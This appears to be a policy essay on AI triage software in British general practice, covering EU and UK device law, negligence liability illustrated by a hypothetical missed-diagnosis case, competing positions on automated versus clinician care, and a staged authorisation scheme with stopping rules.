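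EU device law is stricter than Britain's. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule could put almost all triage software in class III, because a missed heart attack can kill. EU guidance allows lower classes depending on how serious the condition is and how much the decision depends on the software, but even class IIa requires an outside assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the device rules, including Rule 11.

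The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls, setting priorities for ambulances and triaging patients in emergency health care. A GP practice's web form for routine requests does not obviously fit any of these. However, the Act also counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so AI triage software in class IIa or above is covered even if it never handles an emergency.

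A telephone line might be covered on both grounds, because it must screen every call for emergencies before treating it as routine. A fixed question tree may fall outside the Act because, according to its preamble, the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Rule 11 would still apply to those systems.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most non-emergency triage software therefore has until August 2028.

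One duty is human oversight. Makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not require a clinician to approve each triage decision, so autonomous triage is not automatically illegal. But a service would have to explain how anyone could usefully override self-care advice after the patient has hung up, and an audit the following week would be a weak way to do it.

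### Who is liable for one missed case?

Suppose the automated line at an English GP practice mishears "carbimazole" and records that a patient takes no regular medicines. A nurse approves the summary. The patient receives a text advising self-care for his sore throat and telling him to ring at once if he develops a fever. He develops one the next day but waits two more days to ring because he thinks the practice has already checked him. He then spends a month in intensive care with sepsis.

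To win a negligence claim, an injured patient must prove that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the injury. Past rulings on similar questions about people suggest how courts might reason about software.

The practice is the obvious defendant. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist at an emergency department told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court found that the trust had been negligent in giving him misleading information, even though the receptionist had no clinical training. A practice is likewise responsible for what its receptionist tells patients, so it will struggle to deny responsibility for the information they get from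 its telephone system. A state-backed scheme covers negligence claims against NHS general practices in England, so the partners would not normally pay the damages themselves.

Whether the nurse was negligent depends on what her screen showed. Under the test in *Bolam* (1957), a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have done the same. *Bolitho* (1997) added that their view must stand up to logical analysis. If the screen showed "no regular medicines", many competent nurses would have approved the summary. If it showed "medicine not recognised", she should have rung the patient, and the software's recommendation would not excuse her. As her employer, the practice would usually be liable for her mistake. Clinicians often miss errors when they review software's advice, but a court would still ask what a reasonable nurse would have noticed.

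The patient could also sue the developer for negligence. He would have to show that a reasonable developer would not have let the software treat an unrecognised medicine as if he took none. The hazard log could be the most important evidence. It would support his claim if the developer had listed this hazard and done nothing about it, but evidence in the log that the developer had tested a sensible safeguard would help the defence.

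Product liability law could spare him from having to prove carelessness, because a producer is liable for a defective product even if it took care. But it is unsettled whether Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied on its own. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

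The EU has since replaced that law for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. American law is less clear. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot's design proceed, but the parties settled before trial.

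The patient's own delay would probably reduce his damages but not defeat his claim. In *Pidgeon v Doncaster Health Authority* (2002), a laboratory wrongly reported a woman's cervical smear as clear. She ignored repeated reminders to have another and later developed cancer. The court held the health authority liable but cut her damages by two-thirds. The man with the sore throat waited only two days, after being told that his illness was minor, so his reduction might well be smaller. Clear safety-netting advice would strengthen the practice's argument that he should have rung sooner.

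He would still have to prove that correct triage would have made a difference. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen went to hospital vomiting after drinking tea. A nurse telephoned the duty doctor, who told them to go home and see their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the hospital was not liable because the man would have died anyway. The patient on carbimazole has a better case if experts agree that an early blood test and prompt treatment would probably have kept him out of intensive care.

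If the patient wins, the practice and the developer may argue over who pays. Their contract can divide the cost, but neither can use it to exclude liability to the patient for an injury caused by its own negligence. Before buying the software, a practice should check whether the developer will cover such claims and has enough insurance to do so.

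## Where should the line between automated and clinician care be drawn?

Neither device law nor negligence law lists the complaints that software may handle alone, so services and regulators have to draw the line themselves. Proposals range from having a clinician make every final triage decision to letting software triage almost anyone. Three hypothetical callers illustrate how each proposal would work.

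A 30-year-old woman has had a runny nose for two days. She has no fever, takes no medicines and is otherwise well.

A father rings about his ten-week-old daughter, who has a temperature of 38.6°C but is feeding normally. A fever can be the only sign of a serious infection in a baby that young, so she needs to go to hospital now.

A 45-year-old man hurt his back lifting a box a week ago, and since this morning he has been numb between the legs. The numbness can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine (cauda equina syndrome), in which case he may permanently lose control of his bladder unless surgeons operate quickly. He calls for advice about painkillers and won't mention the numbness unless someone asks.

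### A clinician decides every disposition

The Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British GPs, told the MHRA's national commission on AI that these systems should support decisions but leave the final decision to clinicians, who should remain accountable for the patient's care (RCGP, 2026). It argues that a good decision depends on the patient's preferences and circumstances as well as the guideline. For example, the woman with the cold needs different advice if she looks after a husband who is having chemotherapy.

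The college also wants prospective trials before AI tools spread, but very few exist for triage. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, and none used any from general practice.

Other medical bodies agree with the college. RCP (2026), a policy summary from the Royal College of Physicians, says AI must not replace clinical judgement. Pulse's *LMCs call for ‘appropriate controls’ on AI in general practice* reports that local medical committees, which represent GPs, voted that only a fully trained and experienced doctor can effectively challenge an AI's questionable results.

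Having a clinician assess every caller to a telephone line would cost less than it sounds, although cost is the usual objection. NHS 111's figures for 2025/26 imply nearly 17 million dispositions, about 9 million of them without a clinician's assessment. At the Colorado rate of six calls an hour, assessing those 9 million callers would take about 1.5 million hours, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time nurses. Busy periods would require more nurses, but a government could choose to pay for them.

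A more serious weakness is that clinicians often approve bad advice. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where an LLM gave clinicians harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

Applying the rule literally is also dangerous, because the baby's father needs to be told to go to hospital before a clinician has had time to read a summary.

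### Software may escalate but never discharge

A natural change is to let software send people to more urgent care by itself, but let only a clinician tell someone they can stay home. Nurses who use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols already work under a similar rule.

This position has no obvious advocate, but Sivanathan and colleagues come close to defending it in their July 2026 Perspective, an opinion article. They argue that LLMs are not yet safe for autonomous triage because it differs from the tasks on which LLMs score well. An exam question supplies the whole case and requires one answer, whereas a triage call requires a series of decisions about what to ask next and when to stop. Because the value of one question can depend on the next, a system that always picks the single most informative question can do worse than one that plans ahead.

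One of the two possible errors is also much more harmful than the other. A strained back is by far the most likely explanation for the man's pain, so rest and painkillers would be the right advice for most callers who describe it as he does. That advice could be disastrous for him, whereas an unnecessary examination would take up an afternoon.

Their main concern is symptoms that patients don't mention unless asked. A clinician who hears a sparse account considers more possible causes, refers more readily and asks more questions. In the 1,000 simulated headache consultations mentioned earlier, the models' lists of possible diagnoses did not widen as the histories became less complete.

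Sivanathan and colleagues add that LLMs tend to accept what they are told. In one set of tests, models elaborated on invented details in the prompt, such as a false laboratory value, in 50% to 82% of cases. If the man says he has "just pulled a muscle", a model may accept that explanation. On a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions, 76.6% of errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

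The evidence that models fail to ask essential questions is stronger than the explanation Sivanathan and colleagues offer in their Perspective. They blame training, which they say rewards probable and agreeable text and never represents the harm of a missed emergency. But models often err towards caution once they have the facts. ChatGPT Health sent most patients who only needed home care to a doctor, which is hard to reconcile with a model that gives no weight to missed emergencies. Designers can address the failure to ask by setting the essential questions in advance.

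Sivanathan and colleagues want developers to test systems on deliberately incomplete histories, penalise missed emergencies more heavily than needless referrals, and check that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. Their argument favours leaving every discharge to a clinician until a system passes such tests, but they don't call for a permanent ban on automated discharge.

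That would save much less work. The woman with the cold and everyone else who only needs self-care advice would have to wait for a nurse. The software would also send some people to hospital needlessly, with nobody to stop it. Sivanathan and colleagues count this as a failure too, and warn that a system that refers everyone when uncertain has not learned to triage.

### Software may discharge within a fixed list

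Under this proposal, software may discharge patients with certain complaints, and everyone else goes to a clinician. Pharmacy First sets similar limits for pharmacists. Utah's AI office has approved software that works from fixed lists of drugs and acne treatments, with physician review at first. The NHS has gone further in physiotherapy by approving an AI system that treats patients unsupervised, according to The Next Web.

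The strongest argument for a list is that a service can make and test a limited claim, such as that its software is safe for colds, without having to show anything about back pain. A list also addresses much of the Perspective's criticism, because each listed complaint has compulsory red-flag questions. If back pain were on the list, the software would have to ask the man about numbness whether or not he mentioned it.

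However, the software must first put each caller in the right category, and some people who call about indigestion are having heart attacks. Services will also want to automate more complaints because each one saves staff time, but the later additions are likely to be riskier than the first ones.

A list also ignores differences between patients. It would send a healthy 25-year-old with a mild, familiar backache to a clinician just because back pain wasn't on it.

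### Software may discharge when it is certain

Drawing the line by the software's certainty avoids this bluntness, because the software can discharge a clear case of almost anything and escalate a doubtful case of a cold. Saenz and colleagues tested a version of this idea in the autonomous primary care system described earlier, which agreed with clinicians more often when its confidence was above a set threshold. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the threshold also filtered out 82.1% of the diagnoses that proved unrelated to the true diagnosis. But the study included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so it left out many of the patients for whom a measure of certainty would matter most.

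A service can also measure certainty by asking two models and acting only when they agree. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested this on 300 messages that patients had sent to an online doctor service, using keywords to find more of the serious cases. Each model read a message and chose self-care, a routine visit, review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. The five pairs of models tested disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages, which Zhou and Li assumed a person would handle.

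| Label both models chose | How often it was right | Share of all 300 messages with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% | 48% |
| Routine visit | 54–63% | 31% |
| Review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% | 12% |
| Emergency | 45–56% | 9% |

Agreement was fairly reliable for self-care and poor for urgent review. This is partly because self-care messages were four times as common, but Zhou and Li also think the urgent category is inherently ambiguous in a short message. They suggest that services could eventually accept agreed self-care labels automatically, under audit, while people check everything urgent. This is nearly the opposite of letting software escalate but never discharge. Their proposal would close 47 to 75 of the 300 messages, about a sixth to a quarter.

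The test included only 26 emergencies. The best LLM labelled 17 correctly and the other nine one level less urgent, which could leave someone with a stroke waiting a day or two. None of the four leading models labelled an emergency as self-care or a routine visit, but with so few cases, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 11%. Zhou and Li warn against treating the zero count as a guarantee of safety.

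The answer key is also weaker than one made by a panel of doctors. Another LLM wrote the labels, two researchers reviewed them and changed 38%, and no clinician adjudicated the results. The tested models were small or inexpensive, so stronger models may do better.

The study suggests that a service should set a separate certainty threshold for each disposition, because the same level of agreement between models meant a label was almost certainly right in one category and probably wrong in another. Each threshold would need to be tested on enough patients to detect rare misses. Even if the models agreed on self-care for 75 messages and none was an emergency, the true miss rate could still be 4%.

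Even a good threshold wouldn't protect the man with the numbness. If he types, "I hurt my back lifting a box. Which painkiller is best?", two models can agree completely, because nothing in the message suggests danger. Agreement measures how clear the available facts are, and he has left out the numbness. Certainty is therefore more useful as an extra condition within a fixed list than as a replacement for it.

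### Wide autonomy because many people get no timely advice

Supporters of wide autonomy point to patients the existing system fails. Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand* reports that Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said in March 2026 that the NHS could not keep meeting demand in the same ways because "the money isn't there". The government's ten-year plan promises "instant advice" for non-urgent problems through the NHS App. Clow's argument is the best available case for going further, although she did not argue for removing clinicians and NHS England began with a couple of practices.

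The access-based reply to the Perspective is that delay can also harm patients. If the man with the numbness can't reach a careful nurse until tomorrow, software that catches most emergencies tonight could do more good than a nurse who would catch nearly all of them. The Perspective proposes better tests for software, but it doesn't account for patients who come to harm while waiting for those tests to be done.

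Whether this reply holds depends on whom the software reaches. Suppose that ten in every 1,000 people who would otherwise get no timely advice need urgent care, and that six of those ten would seek it anyway. If eight seek it after using the software, the software has helped two people. Suppose the software also replaces nurses for other callers, that the same share of them need urgent care, and that nine in ten of those would have sought it after speaking to a nurse. Then one more person goes without urgent care for every 1,000 callers moved from a nurse to the software. With these made-up figures, the software does more good than harm only if fewer than two callers lose a nurse for each person who would otherwise have had no advice.

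The benefit could also be zero. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, using an LLM did not improve people's choice of disposition. If that holds for real patients, a general chatbot helps nobody in the first group, and every caller who uses it instead of speaking to a nurse is at greater risk.

Software may diagnose more accurately when it leads the interview. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which agents that asked systematic questions produced more accurate lists of diagnoses than agents that let the user lead. Their lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who worked from the same conversations. These results are encouraging for automation, but they concern diagnoses of everyday illness, not missed emergencies.

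### The three calls under each position

The labelling rules that Zhou and Li used are a rough guide to the right level of care. They class a mild runny nose as self-care. They class a fever in a baby under three months as an emergency, along with back pain that occurs with numbness between the legs. New neurological symptoms need review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care if they are sudden.

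| Position | Adult's cold | Feverish baby | Back pain with new numbness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides everything | Self-care, after a wait | Hospital, but only once a clinician responds | Hospital, if the clinician asks about numbness |
| Software escalates only | Self-care, after a wait | Hospital at once | Hospital at once if he reports numbness; otherwise a clinician must ask |
| Fixed list | Self-care at once | Hospital at once | Clinician, because back pain is not on the list; hospital at once if he reports numbness |
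| Certainty | Self-care at once, if certain | Hospital at once, if certain | Possibly self-care, if nobody asks |
| Wide autonomy | Self-care at once | Hospital at once | Possibly self-care, if nobody asks |

The call about the baby is the easiest to automate, even though it is an emergency, because her father volunteers the two facts needed to decide what to do. Any service can write a fixed rule for it. A clinician adds little except delay, so supporters of clinician control should make an exception for such calls.

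Automation saves the most work on cases like the cold, where a mistake is unlikely to do much harm. The back pain is harder, because the man's first description sounds almost as harmless as the cold. Putting a clinician in charge doesn't guarantee that he goes to hospital, since a nurse who approves a summary that omits the numbness will also send him home. A required question about numbness would protect him, whoever asks it. A certainty-based or widely autonomous system could make that question compulsory, but it would then rely on a list of red flags for each complaint, which is most of the fixed-list position.

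### What the positions disagree about

Supporters of the five positions could accept the same studies and still disagree, partly because they compare software with different things. The RCGP compares it with a GP who knows the patient, while Clow compares it with a service that can't keep up. Either comparison can be right, depending on the hour, so a service might reasonably allow software more freedom at 3am than at 11am.

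They also disagree about the acceptable miss rate, though they seldom state one. RCGP wants evidence of how often AI tools fail before anyone adopts them, but does not say what rate would be low enough. Those who argue for access imply that a higher rate is acceptable, because they count an unanswered caller as a kind of miss. Unless both sides name a figure, a trial can't settle their dispute, since each can call the same result good or bad.

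People also disagree about whether anyone would notice rare harms. A 60-year-old man developed bromide poisoning after he asked ChatGPT for advice and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. am730's *AI健康建議準唔準*, a Hong Kong news report on an article in *Nature Health*, reports that his doctors could not see the conversation. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of faulty medical products, but RCGP says the scheme has received very few about AI, despite anecdotes of safety problems. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* adds that many clinicians don't know the scheme covers AI.

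A service can't correct harms it doesn't detect, which cautious people see as a reason to limit automation. Supporters of access can reply that nobody counts the people harmed by unanswered phones either. Both are right, so there is a good case for paying for linked records before arguing further about how much autonomy automated triage should have.

Finally, the people harmed by triage errors are mostly not the people who benefit from automation. If the software wrongly reassures the man with back pain, he may live with the injury for decades, while the service saves a few minutes of a nurse's time and other callers get through sooner. Under-triage may also disproportionately affect people who describe their symptoms in unexpected ways. When the software is too cautious, other patients wait longer in emergency departments.

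Compensation can shift some of the financial loss when triage misses a serious condition, but it can't fully repair the injury. The RCGP wants liability to fall on the organisations best able to reduce the risk, which for a badly designed question would usually be the developer. That would give developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't fit easily with the college's view that clinicians should remain accountable, because a GP can do very little about a question the software never asked.

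### Widening autonomy in stages

A service can move the line over time, starting with a clinician deciding everything and giving the software more freedom as evidence accumulates. Britain's national commission proposed something similar in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September. New AI models would be closely supervised at first and would receive fuller authorisation after being shown to work well in real use, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. HTN reports that the early users would be health care providers that can show they are ready for AI.

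According to minutes described by Patient Safety Learning, the commissioners advised that AI should progress as human professionals do, taking on riskier work only after it has done simpler work well. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because someone supervising a learner, such as a driving instructor, sees a mistake as it happens, whereas a triage service may never find out about one.

The government published its response on 6 October. The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but this does not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). For now, services would have to design the stages themselves, and a sensible design for triage would have four.

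| Stage | Who decides what the patient is told | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A clinician, who cannot see the software's disposition | The service and its clinical safety officer |
| Prior review | A clinician, who sees the software's proposal; emergencies go to hospital at once | The regional NHS body |
| Audited autonomy | The software, for one listed complaint | The MHRA and NHS England |
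| Extension by complaint | The software, for each further complaint that has passed the earlier stages | The MHRA and NHS England, for each complaint |

In silent running, the software triages real contacts but nobody acts on its dispositions. The cheapest method is to give it recordings of nurses' calls, but this would hide its most dangerous weakness, which is failing to ask about important symptoms. The nurse would already have asked the man about numbness, so the software would only have to read his answer. The software therefore needs to interview some patients itself before a nurse assesses them from scratch. This takes more of the patients' time, so they should be free to refuse. As an exception to silent running, the software must alert the nurse at once if it suspects an emergency.

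Silent running can measure the software's sensitivity without letting its mistakes send anyone home. If 0.5% of callers need urgent care, 20,000 contacts will include about 100 such callers. Software that identified 95 of the 100 would probably have a true sensitivity between 89% and 98%. It would pass in the earlier example of lower-risk callers, where a sensitivity of about 86% was enough to keep misses below one in 1,000 discharges. The service would still need hospital records to find patients whom both the nurse and the software had missed.

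Clinicians then test the software in ordinary use by reviewing its advice before patients receive it. The service should log the clinicians' corrections and plant errors to check that the clinicians catch them. If clinicians keep raising the urgency for the same complaint, the software isn't ready to move to the next stage for that complaint.

Audited autonomy should begin with one complaint, such as colds, and with follow-up of every discharged patient. Randomly sending some eligible callers to a nurse instead would provide a comparison group. Other complaints can be added later, but each should start with silent running, and some may never reach autonomy.

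### When to stop, and when to test again

The service should write its stopping rules before the first automated discharge, because people who have invested in a system can easily explain away bad results. Some events should stop automated discharge at once. For example, if the software discharges a patient who reported a red flag, a rule has failed and the service should not wait for a second case.

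The service should count other misses, since even good software will have a few. Suppose the agreed limit is one miss in 2,000 discharges. A service at that limit should expect three misses in 6,000 discharges. The table compares two possible rules, assuming that follow-up finds every miss.

| Pause after this many misses in 6,000 discharges | Chance of pausing software that misses 1 in 2,787 | Chance of pausing software that misses 1 in 1,000 |
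|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 85% |
| 7 | 1% | 39% |

Pausing the software only after seven misses would almost never interrupt acceptable software, but it would usually fail to stop software with twice the permitted miss rate. Pausing after four misses is better. It would sometimes interrupt a safe system, but callers can go back to a nurse while someone investigates. The service needs enough nurses to take those calls, so it should not cut their number as soon as automated discharge begins.

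A service should also check whether the software works equally well for everyone. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest reviewing a model if its sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups. That threshold is sensible, but small services can't measure such a difference. To have a good chance of distinguishing 95% sensitivity from 90%, a service would need about 430 urgent callers in each group. If 0.5% of contacts are urgent, that means about 86,000 contacts per group, so small services would have to pool their results.

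Updates need their own rule because AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift", as MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon puts it in Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The commission recommends change control plans agreed in advance, which Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* compares to an approach the FDA already uses. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains that regulators could authorise some changes beforehand, so developers need not apply again for each one.

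For triage, such a plan could allow a developer to correct a clinic's opening hours or reword a sentence after a short test. Adding a question or rule should require rerunning every vignette, followed by a period of prior review. A new underlying model should return to silent running, because it may ask different questions. Replaying old conversations through it isn't enough, since the previous model chose the questions in them. The service also needs a contract that stops the developer from changing the model without notice.

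Frequent updates could keep a system in silent running indefinitely. Developers would then have to choose between using the newest model and keeping permission to discharge patients. For colds, an older model with a known miss rate is probably the better choice.

### Who should approve each stage?

The more the software affects patients' care, the stricter its approval should be. Silent running leaves the clinician's decision unchanged, so the service and its clinical safety officer can approve it. Prior review affects what patients are told, so it needs stricter approval. RCGP argues that practices should not each have to repeat much the same risk assessment. A regional NHS body could do it once for all of them.

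Audited autonomy needs approval from people who don't gain from the savings. The MHRA could authorise the software for named complaints, and NHS England could decide which services are ready to use it. Because NHS England has an interest in reducing demand on practices, independent evaluators should report the results to both bodies and to the public. The developer should supply evidence at every stage but have no role in approval.

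Patients should help set the acceptable miss rate, because they bear the consequences. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, says patients want clear accountability and want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Some patients may accept automated discharge for a cold once they see the evidence, but regulators shouldn't assume they will.

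Stopping automated discharge should require much less authority than starting it. A clinical safety officer who sees a dangerous pattern should be able to switch off the discharge function that day, without asking the developer or a national body. Only the bodies that approved it should be able to switch it back on.
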